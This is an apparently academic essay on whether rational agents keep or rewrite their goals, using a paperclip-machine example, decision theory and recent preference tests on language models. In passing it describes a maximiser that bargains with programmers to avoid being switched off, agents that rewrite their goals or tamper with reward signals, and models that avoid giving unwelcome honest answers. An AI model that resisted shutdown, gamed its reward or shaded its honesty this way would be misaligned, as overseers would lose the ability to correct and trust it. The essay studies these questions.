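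An agent can also have a reason to rewrite its goals when its present and future preferences conflict. The investor who gives everything after the present half weight plans to give up 4 units of utility to gain 6 one period later, but refuses on the day. If she could rewrite her preferences the evening before, she would make herself give the later gain full weight. The investment would then be worth −4 + 6 = 2 on the day, and she would go through with it. Everitt and colleagues rule out this kind of conflict in their model by applying the same factor γ at every step.

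### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the argument for goal preservation even when an agent's preferences are consistent and nobody is offering it a reward. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to agents with almost any final goal and so can't assume that a particular goal, such as making paperclips, is worth having.

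Suppose the machine decides on Monday whether to keep its goal, and the wire arrives on Tuesday. The objection then goes as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to a goal that it has.
2. On Monday the machine has the goal of making paperclips. It can't make any yet, so it isn't neglecting to make them.
3. On Monday night it gives up the goal.
4. On Tuesday it makes staples. It takes no steps towards paperclips, but paperclips are no longer its goal.
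5. So at no point does it have a goal and fail to take a means that the goal requires.

An obvious reply is that the failure happens on Monday, when the machine still has the goal of making paperclips and must keep that goal to make any. If it had to order wire on Monday and didn't, we would call that irrational even though the paperclips weren't due until Tuesday, and keeping the goal is just as necessary as ordering the wire.

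Southan and colleagues answer that lacking the wire differs from lacking the goal. A machine without wire would still want paperclips on Tuesday and fail to get them, whereas a machine that had dropped the goal would no longer want them, so it wouldn't have failed to get anything it wanted. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of the means it will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself.

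The difference is real, but it doesn't obviously justify the exception. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to inherit her house, knows that this requires a will, and never writes one. By the time the daughter loses the house, the mother is dead and has no goals. But she neglected a necessary means to her goal while she still had it. So an agent can't be excused just because it will no longer have the goal when things go wrong. A defender of the exception would need to explain why losing a goal in a rewrite is different from losing it in death.

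The objection is more plausible if rationality allows a person to give up an end instead of intending the means to it. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way defends the view that a person must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. Someone who wants to run a marathon and knows she has to train for it can meet this requirement by training or by giving up on the marathon, and both are acceptable ways to avoid incoherence. On a narrower view, she must intend to train as long as she intends to run the marathon, and giving it up removes the requirement rather than meeting it.

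However, someone can meet the wider requirement without being reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* points out that the runner could also meet it by ceasing to believe that she has to train. That seems less rational than training or giving up on the marathon, although all three would make her coherent. The machine could likewise drop its goal without breaking any rule of coherence, even though the goal gives it every reason not to.

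A machine that chooses whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips will keep its goal whichever account is right. On Monday, it expects 800 paperclips under option K and none under S or B, so it chooses K without having to judge whether giving up its goal would be irrational. The third theorem of Everitt and colleagues likewise requires only that the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and scores them by its present utility function.

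Southan and colleagues reply that they are disputing a norm, not making a prediction. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. They deny only that means-rationality forbids an agent from giving the goal up. They also accept that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligent machine to keep its goals, such as how its designers build it.

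This makes their position consistent but also limits what it proves. They describe the claim they reject as one about what a rational agent "will tend to" do, and an agent can tend to do something that no norm requires. Their argument is most effective against the inference that an agent will keep a goal just because it is rational and has that goal. That inference also fails in the model of Everitt and colleagues, where a hedonistic agent may start with the same utility function as a realistic one and pursue its aims just as skilfully, yet rewrite its goal at the first opportunity. To predict whether an agent will keep its goal, an observer has to know both what it wants now and how it scores its own future.

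## When an agent has changed its goals, which were its own?

The paperclip machine had enough wire for 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 staples. It could have kept its goal and made 800 paperclips (option K), but it rewrote its goal and made 900 staples (option S). Its contentment afterwards is weak evidence of what it valued when it chose, since it would approve of any goal it had. An observer who wants to know what it valued then has to explain the choice itself.

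### Five explanations and four tests

At least five explanations fit what the machine did:

- **Blunder:** it wanted paperclips, but misjudged what S would do or slipped while choosing.
- **High score:** it wanted to score well by whatever utility function it had at the time, like the agents that Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic.
- **Dated goal:** it always wanted paperclips before a certain day and staples after it.
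- **Bargain:** it wanted paperclips, and expected someone else to make more of them if it gave up the goal.
- **No stable goal:** its choices came from habits and passing influences that never amounted to a ranking of outcomes.

Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story in which programmers may switch off their paperclip maximiser because they fear it will one day turn them into paperclips. The maximiser bargains with them by giving their wishes half the weight in its utility function, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off.

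Suppose we could go back to before the switch and run four tests. We could show the machine what S and K produce and let it choose again. We could offer it option B, the rewrite that gives every outcome the maximum score. We could offer to turn the wire into 900 staples ourselves, without changing its goal. Or, a week earlier, we could offer to lock its goal permanently in return for enough wire to make ten paperclips.

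| Explanation | Shown what S and K produce | Offered option B | Offered 900 staples without a rewrite | Asked to pay for a lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | Switches to K | Refuses | Refuses | Pays if it expects to blunder |
| High score | Stays with S | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses, even if the lock is free |
| Dated goal | Stays with S | Refuses | Accepts | Won't pay, but doesn't mind a free lock |
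| Bargain | Stays with S, if it trusts its partner | Refuses, unless its partner wants B | Refuses, unless its partner only wants staples | Refuses, even if the lock is free |
| No stable goal | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

A high-score machine refuses the staples because it would still be scoring outcomes in paperclips, and 900 staples would score nothing. It accepts option B, which scores 1, while S scores only 0.9. So if the machine chose S to get a high score, either it couldn't choose B or it didn't think of it. The best sign that the machine has no stable goal would be answers that change with the wording or order of the offers. tsvibt suggests asking instead which direction a mind ends up pushing the world in. Here the answer is towards paperclips and then towards staples, but that doesn't explain the change.

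The lock is informative because an agent with one consistent goal and good judgement has no use for it. Ainslie points out in *Dangers of Willpower* that the consistent maximiser of economic theory never has a reason to buy disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol sickening, to stop himself from drinking later. Some addicts do restrict themselves this way. Yuengert argues that the rational addiction model of George Stigler, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy explains some features of addiction but not these restrictions. If the paperclip machine gives up paperclips for a lock, it probably expects to do something later that it now wants to prevent. It should give up ten of its 800 paperclips if it thinks its chance of blundering is above 1.25%.

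These predictions all assume a fairly competent planner. If the machine accepts option B, it may want a high score, or it may want paperclips and have misunderstood the offer. If it stays with S after seeing the figures, it may not want paperclips, or it may want them but be bad at using new information. Its answers are part of its policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too, and a planner that ignores its goal could produce any row of the table.

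The tests are still useful to an observer who assumes that the machine handles simple, clearly described choices well. This assumption is modest, but the observer can't establish it from the machine's record, because years of efficient paperclip production would be evidence of competence only if the machine's goal were to make paperclips.

### One goal for the whole history

The dated goal is a special case of a utility function over whole histories. Everitt and colleagues let utility depend on everything an agent has done and observed. This is useful because a designer can then build the agent's actions into its goal, which can stop the agent from earning credit by tampering with its reward signal. But, as with the snack buyer, the same freedom lets an observer fit one unchanging function to any sequence of choices.

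We can test a particular dated goal, such as wanting paperclips until day 30 and staples from then on. A machine that had always had this goal would prepare for the switch. If we offered it a choice on day 29 between one extra paperclip and 500 extra staples a fortnight later, it would take the staples, unless it cared very little about the future. If it took the paperclip, we could reject the simple dated goal. A machine with the dated goal would also resist any attempt to delete the staple clause from its utility function, for the same reason that a realistic agent usually keeps its goal.

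However, someone could then propose a more complicated function, on which staples don't count if the machine arranged for them before day 30. There is always another exception to add, and an observer who accepts them all can never find that the machine made a mistake or changed its mind. The functions that fit the machine's past behaviour also lead to different predictions. One scores staples higher from day 30 onwards, while another does so only until day 40 and then scores paperclips higher again. Both fit the first 39 days.

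In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) examines a more principled version of the idea that values never change. Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday. You enjoy lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end, so you should ask for chocolate. It seems natural to say that you value the pleasure of taste all week and that only its source changes.

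This works less well for Aneri, who is choosing between training for the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her fairly well. Police work would frustrate her at first, but it would probably lead her to value conformity much more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation does now. To describe her values as constant, we have to find something that she wants throughout. Pettigrew thinks the most natural candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time.

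On that view, we should score each moment of Aneri's life by the values she has at that moment, so she ought to join the police. Pettigrew objects that this ignores what she values now, and asks what it would mean to value something if you would accept any change of values that made you easier to satisfy. His other example is Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but knows that she will stop caring once she has finished it. She never has the finished novel at a time when she wants it, so the rule gives her no reason to write it, even though it would hardly be irrational for her to start.

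The high-score machine also works by scoring each moment by the values held at that moment, and under this rule option B is the better choice. So if we describe every change as part of one constant goal, we lose both predictive power and the distinction between achieving our goals and changing them to match what we get.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

If goals can change, we need to know how an agent should choose when it can see the change coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. The economist Robert Strotz analysed such cases in the 1950s, and in 1976 Hammond gave the example of a potential addict who would like to try a drug and then stop, but will want to continue once she has tried it. Suppose she rates the outcomes as follows.

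| When she rates them | Try it and stop | Try it and become addicted | Never try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trying | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| After trying | 5 | 8 | No longer possible |

What she does depends on how she plans:

- A naive chooser picks the best plan by her present tastes and assumes that she will carry it out. She tries the drug, expecting 10, and becomes addicted, which she had rated 0.
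- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and treats it as fixed. Trying the drug would lead to addiction, so she compares 0 with 6 and never tries it.
- A resolute chooser, whom the philosopher Edward McClennen later defended, makes a plan and sticks to it. She tries the drug and stops, which she had rated 10, although by then she would rather continue.

The naive chooser makes the same mistake as the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, while the sophisticated chooser has the foresight of their realistic agent. Of the three choosers, only the sophisticated one would give up utility for a lock. She would give up as much as 4 units for a treatment that guaranteed she would stop, because it would turn the 0 into a 10. The resolute chooser doesn't need the treatment, and the naive chooser wrongly thinks she doesn't either. So if the paperclip machine turns down a lock,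 it may be naive about what it will do.

All three choosers have the same tastes, but an observer who inferred tastes directly from outcomes would conclude that one wants to be addicted, one dislikes the drug, and one enjoys it in moderation. The resolute chooser is especially hard to interpret because, when she stops, she acts exactly like someone whose tastes never changed. We would need some other sign, such as visible effort, to tell them apart.

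A consistent record of choices doesn't show that an agent's tastes stayed the same. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) studies people with changing tastes who spread their consumption of a single good over time. It gives two sufficient conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers follow the same plan and an unchanging utility function represents it. It also derives Afriat-style tests for such behaviour. Someone who passes these tests may have had constant tastes, or changing tastes that happened to produce consistent choices.

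### The nobleman and the parent

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case of someone who tries to lock his goals. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

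The document is good evidence of what the young man wants and what he expects to happen, but much weaker evidence that the ideals are more truly his than whatever replaces them. At fifty he might pay just as much to have the document destroyed, and could say just as sincerely that he had finally come to his senses. His wife's promise to the younger man may give her a good reason to keep it, but that reason doesn't help establish which goals are his own.

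The nobleman at least has some idea of what he is rejecting. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with choices where the person choosing lacks even that. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what someone most cares about. Eating a durian, a pungent fruit whose taste people find very hard to describe, is only epistemically transformative, since it leaves the eater much the same person. Having a first child is often both.

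This makes it hard to measure someone's utility for parenthood by offering her lotteries. Before she becomes a parent, she has a poor idea of the outcome, and afterwards her answers reflect values that the outcome has changed. Paul suggests she could instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

Pettigrew replies that someone deciding whether to become a parent can treat her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would come to rate parenthood 9 and a 40% chance that she would rate it 2, her expected later rating is 6.2. Paul answers that someone who gets such numbers from statistics about other parents isn't choosing authentically, that is, from her own point of view. Even if the numbers are good, she can't work out from them how much her later rating should count.

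We can't settle which goals were the agent's own just by asking her later self. Pettigrew discusses a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that the nudge may have changed the person's values, so her approval may be a product of the nudge.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

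Pettigrew proposes that we treat a person as a group of selves and combine their utility functions, much as a committee might combine its members' opinions. In any possible course of events *s*, the utility to use in making a decision is

$$U(s) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, u_{s,i}(s),$$

where *u<sub>s,i</sub>* is the utility function the person has at time *i* in that course of events, and α<sub>i</sub> is the weight of the self who exists then. The weights add up to 1. Probabilities come from the present self alone, because her present beliefs should already take account of what her other selves believe.

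Suppose Aneri rates conservation work 6, now and in the future. She now rates police work 3, but would rate it 7 after some years in the police. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, conservation work scores 6 and police work scores 3α + 7(1 − α). She should join the police only if α is below a quarter. She would always choose conservation under a rule that considered only her present values, and the police under one that considered only her future values.

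For the paperclip machine, with both goals scored from 0 to 1, option K scores 0.8 whatever the weights. If α is now the weight of the paperclip goal, S scores 0.9(1 − α) and B scores 1 − α. The machine should prefer S to K only if α is below one-ninth, and it should prefer B to S unless α is 1. A machine that gives all the weight to its present goal scores the options as a realistic agent does, and one that gives it no weight scores them as a hedonistic agent does. The results also depend on how we compare units of paperclip utility with units of staple utility. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem.

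Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with the objection that a person's present utilities already include how much she cares about her future values, so there is nothing left to combine. He accepts this objection for anyone who thinks utilities merely represent preferences. But he holds that utilities measure real mental states, so he distinguishes Aneri's "local" utilities, which record what she values at a given time, from the utilities she should use to decide.

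If Pettigrew is right, choices are even less informative about values than they seemed. Aneri's choice reflects only the combined utilities. If she turns down the police, we can't tell from that choice alone whether she gives her present self a lot of weight or expects to enjoy the job less than we assumed.

The rule's recommendation can also reverse when we describe the same options in more detail. Pettigrew illustrates this by adapting a result of Matthias Hild's. Two friends, Maura and Noni, can go to a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which each rates 0. Maura rates the film 3 if it is about the president and −5 if it is about the city, and is 75% confident that it is about the president. Noni's ratings and beliefs are the other way round. Each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from the film, so they agree to go. But if we list the two kinds of film separately and average the friends'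 ratings of each, both kinds score −1, so by the rule the friends should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that the selves of one person can produce the same reversal, and argues that his theory can deal with it. Until we know which description to use, we can't say which option the group of selves prefers.

The most serious objection concerns the weights. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses Fernando, who can make a binding commitment to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's formula requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it can support either choice. Pettigrew also argues that it is reasonable, though not compulsory, to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. With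 that weighting, Fernando should commit the money.

Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but expects to prefer charity later. The same argument implies that she should commit her money to the portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable for her to favour her later self, whose values are better. Pettigrew can allow this, since he never claimed that closeness was the only consideration. But if the moral quality of a self's values can also affect its weight, an observer must decide which values are good before using the weights to identify which values are a person's own.

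Pettigrew considers using second-order desires to settle the question instead. He imagines Giang, who values seriousness and not frivolity but would like to value frivolity a little more. Giang has a reason to spend time with a more light-hearted friend, because his present self approves of the values he would acquire. This answer works for Giang, but it fails when people's second-order desires change along with their other desires, as when someone who is content not to want children becomes a parent who is content to have wanted them.

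### When the world turns out to be different

So far, we have assumed that the machine knew what counted as a paperclip. But an agent may have to revise its goal because it has learned that the world isn't as it thought. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being an agent's model of what the world contains. For example, a machine might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case it can no longer tell which states of the world its goal favours.

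De Blanc works through a simple example of a crisis. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc's method looks for a translation between the two models under which each predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with those of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth places with the two old middle places, and divided the new central place about equally between them. The agent can then score each new place by what it corresponds to in the old model, so it should go to the right end, as we would expect.

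The answer would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same translation gives the new second place a score of 1 and the central place about 0.5, but nothing in the agent's original goal determines whether the central place should score half as much. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. Designers could avoid the problem by defining goals in terms of what the agent observes, since new theories don't change its sensors. De Blanc rejects this because an agent could manipulate its observations, as with the delusion box.

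Everyday goals are open to the same doubts. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether a staple counts as a paperclip, and whether something would count if it were 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it snapped on first use. If the machine's goal was always to make things that hold sheets of paper together, then S produces 900 of them and K only 800. The machine would have chosen correctly without changing its terminal goal, and would earlier have made paperclips only because it hadn't considered whether staples counted.

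To check this, we could offer it extra staples well before the switch, with an explanation of what staples do. If it accepted them as readily as paperclips, the broader goal would look more likely. If the machine had never considered staples, though, it would be harder to tell whether it already had the broader goal or acquired it when we explained them. tsvibt makes the general point that gaining the understanding needed to define a goal may also change an agent's values.

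Petersen raises a puzzle, which he traces to David Hume, about any such revision. If an agent changes its terminal goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, which was its real terminal goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. The bargain seems to escape this dilemma, because the machine gives up wanting paperclips for the sake of paperclips. But the machine doesn't conclude that paperclips were the wrong goal, only that giving up the goal would better serve it.

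Petersen argues that goals often start out vague, and that an agent can make them more precise by finding the version that fits best with its other goals and beliefs. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we could say that his terminal goal changed or that he learned what happiness consists of, and Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two. In *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), he also warns of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent adjusts what it wants to suit what it can easily get, as when a person who can't reach some grapes decides they were never worth having. So if an agent's revised goal is much easier to satisfy, an observer has some reason to doubt that the agent has discovered what it wanted all along.

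### Is the staple maker the same agent?

Asking which goals were the machine's own also assumes that a single machine had both sets of goals. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character Sharon Street developed from an example of Parfit's. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, but cares about it as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday, with less anaesthetic, to save money. Since she knows she will want to cancel, she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she looks like someone whose terminal goals change twice a week, and Street is tempted to say that two agents are at war in one body.

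Software agents would face this difficulty routinely, because programs can be copied, merged and moved between machines. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes we might identify such agents by their values, as "teleological threads", rather than by their bodies or memories. On that view, the paperclip maker ceased to exist when it took option S, and a successor that wanted staples got its wire. Each goal belonged to a different agent, so neither agent changed its goal.

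Petersen also uses the idea of threads to argue that if there is no sharp line between an agent and its successors, there is none between an agent and its predecessors, and that a machine's predecessors include the people who designed it. A machine that is unsure what counts as a paperclip should therefore consider why they wanted paperclips, which would lead it to make useful ones. He extends the argument to the goals of people in general, and estimates a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He acknowledges that the argument fails for a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal. The argument also seems to require that the machine care about what its predecessors wanted, and a machine could know its whole history without caring.

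Identifying agents by their goals also makes it true by definition that no agent ever changes its terminal goal, because any new goal would belong to a new agent. A utility function over whole histories gives the same result, because it treats the behaviour before and after the change as serving a single goal. In either case, we could no longer ask whether a particular agent is likely to keep its goals, which its owners would want to know.

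We usually identify people by their bodies, memories and relationships, which can survive a change of values. By that standard the older nobleman is the same man, with a claim to the land and a wife who made him a promise. The younger nobleman asked her to use his ideals as the standard instead. Even if she knew everything about both men's lives and values, she would still have to decide which standard to apply when the older one asks for her consent.

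## What have preference tests on AI systems found?

To learn the paperclip machine's preferences, we would have had to make it different offers before its switch. Researchers can do something similar with a language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and replies to written prompts. Unless someone retrains it, each new conversation starts from the same state, so researchers can offer it the same choice many times, changing one detail at a time.

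Nearly all these experiments apply the choice test, but they differ in whether the model has to act on its choice. If it only reports which of two described outcomes it would prefer, the result is a stated preference, whereas having to do what it picked brings the result closer to what economists call a revealed preference.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Because answers can vary, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

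Their random-utility model gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows its utility to fluctuate from one answer to the next. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and each variance is a half, the language model should pick the horse 84% of the time. Like noisy rationality, this assumes that the planner's mistakes are random.

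The fitted function correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting. The figure was 50.3% for a program that answered at random, so the method doesn't just find patterns in random answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the snack buyer's. Several other measures also changed with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues judged by scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge.

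| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Share of left-out choices predicted correctly | 0.76 |
| Gap between a lottery's utility and its expected utility | −0.87 |
| Error in explaining the utility of a step by where it leads | −0.56 |
| Share of open questions answered with the highest-utility option | 0.87 |

The third measure comes from 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. More capable models tended to rate working hard as if they valued it for the promotion. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

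All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are now historical. In the best-known finding, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny ranking people by country when asked directly. An observer could treat either the denial or the pattern in its choices as the mistake, and the fitted function doesn't determine which one is.

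Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the larger models' choices from the models' internal activity, almost as well as from the fitted utilities. This is some evidence that the ranking corresponds to something inside the model, as the mental-state view requires, but it doesn't show that the model wants the outcomes it ranks highly.

When a language model gives one-word answers, part of the fit is automatic. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score and, under standard settings, picks one by the rule of noisy rationality, with the scores as values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this rule is exactly a standard economic model of choice. But a habit of answering "A" would raise the score of "A" just as a preference for option A would.

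To check that their method could find a utility function, the researchers trained an open-source model to have two known levels of risk aversion, one at a time. They recovered both levels accurately from choices the model had not seen in training. As with the paperclip maximiser, we know this model's goal because someone stipulated it. The method works when a model has a utility function of the assumed form, but an ordinary model may not have one.

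### Order, wording and indifference

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, and it always answered "A", whichever option was listed first. When they changed the sum to $10,000 or $1,000, its choice depended on the money. They concluded that always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say so. Averaging over both orders counts this behaviour as a tie, which made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

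The averaging is sensible, but the improvement doesn't prove that the models were indifferent. GPT-4o might have been unable to rank the car against the money. A small bonus could have helped to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank, as with the trip and the bicycle, but the example uses jumps of thousands of dollars.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, take a stricter view, arguing that a preference cycle is incoherent whether it comes from a bias towards one position or from inconsistent values. Among the 20 models they tested, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models with strong position biases weakened this to −0.60. For choices between work tasks, the correlation with those models excluded was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

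Small changes in wording seem to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and after long passages of code. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these variations.

Changes to the apparent situation can matter more. In a Federal Reserve paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) had models divide money in standard economic games and assumed they were weighing their own payoff against a dislike of inequality. Most favoured equal splits, and the estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than experimenters usually find in people. But hiding the social context moved the models towards maximising their payoff. As with the dinner guest and the last apple, an observer has to decide whether the prompts with and without that context offer the same options.

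Forced choices can also create the appearance of a preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in moral dilemmas. In one version, the models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended. When comparing values in the abstract, they gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time.

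Allowing neutral answers greatly changed how well the two rankings agreed. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its abstract ranking and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. When it could be neutral about the abstract values, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer judgements remained. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

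Mahajan and colleagues applied the choice test to hypothetical cases and ranked values using only the decisive answers. This assumes that a decisive answer reflects a priority rather than a bias in how the model picks. It also discards some sensible indecisive answers, since whether privacy matters more than truthfulness often depends on the case.

### Do the preferences extend to new cases?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a set about an endangered species might run from slightly slowing its decline to restoring it completely. After checking the sets with another language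 model, they kept 100.

They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. This is again the choice test on hypothetical outcomes, but it assumes less about the planner than fitting a utility function does. It requires only that improving an option doesn't make the model less likely to choose it.

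On average, the models passed 59.5% of the comparisons. When they compared two versions from the same set directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So they usually recognised the improvement but didn't always respond to it consistently when comparing a version with something else. The table shows the pass rates for models tested with and without reasoning, a setting that lets a model work through a problem before answering.

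| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more than model size, and the results for the three GPT-5.4 models support this. But GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning on. The full-sized GPT-5.4 also did worse than the Mini version in both settings, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with capability.

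The test is strict, because one small dip across seven versions is enough to fail. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of producing a dip, a model would pass only about 61% of the time. The choices mostly moved in the right direction, and knowing which version a model was looking at helped predict choices left out of the analysis. These results are therefore compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that a utility function predicts most choices, but they show that an observer shouldn't rely on that function for every small variation of the options.

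### Do models act on their stated preferences?

Some studies that contrast stated and revealed preferences use hypothetical cases for both. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. According to Wang and colleagues, in one scenario the model has to decide whether to divert a trolley. They object that no model would plausibly think the trolley was real, so its decision is just another stated preference.

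A hypothetical penalty raises the same problem. In a game from *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 brings a period of shutdown. Wang and colleagues count this as a stated preference too. The prompt also gives the model the goal of maximising points, so a model that picked 3 might accept shutdown or might just be following instructions.

In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, models had to do the tasks they chose. In one, a model chose between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40, or between writing fewer metaphors and writing more. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the answers were the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The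 estimates imply that, other things being equal, a model would pick such a question only about 14% of the time.

In Wang and colleagues' statistical model, the planner chooses between options with random error and may favour whichever comes first or second. Any other pattern in the choices is treated as preference. But a language model that expected to make mistakes in a long list might choose the shorter one to be more accurate, in which case avoiding tedium would be at most an instrumental goal. It is also unclear whether doing more work is any burden to a language model. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether language models have experiences.

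They also found that models nearly always preferred questions designed to prompt the kind of writing they do when free to write anything. A language model had written these questions, whereas the alternatives came from users of the website Quora. Since the models generally preferred well-written questions, writing quality may explain part of this result. The study included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by the time it appeared in August 2026.

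In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

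| Prompt | Compared with | Share of decided contests won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to, but a high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of their writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes don't show that a model has an incentive to bring those outcomes about.

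Their test assumes a planner that works harder for a better reward. A model might instead do each task equally well whoever benefits, or doubt that the sponsor exists. The models did respond to harmful outcomes, so they weren't ignoring the consequences described in the prompt. The results are still good evidence that an observer can't use a model's answers to forced choices to predict how hard it will work.

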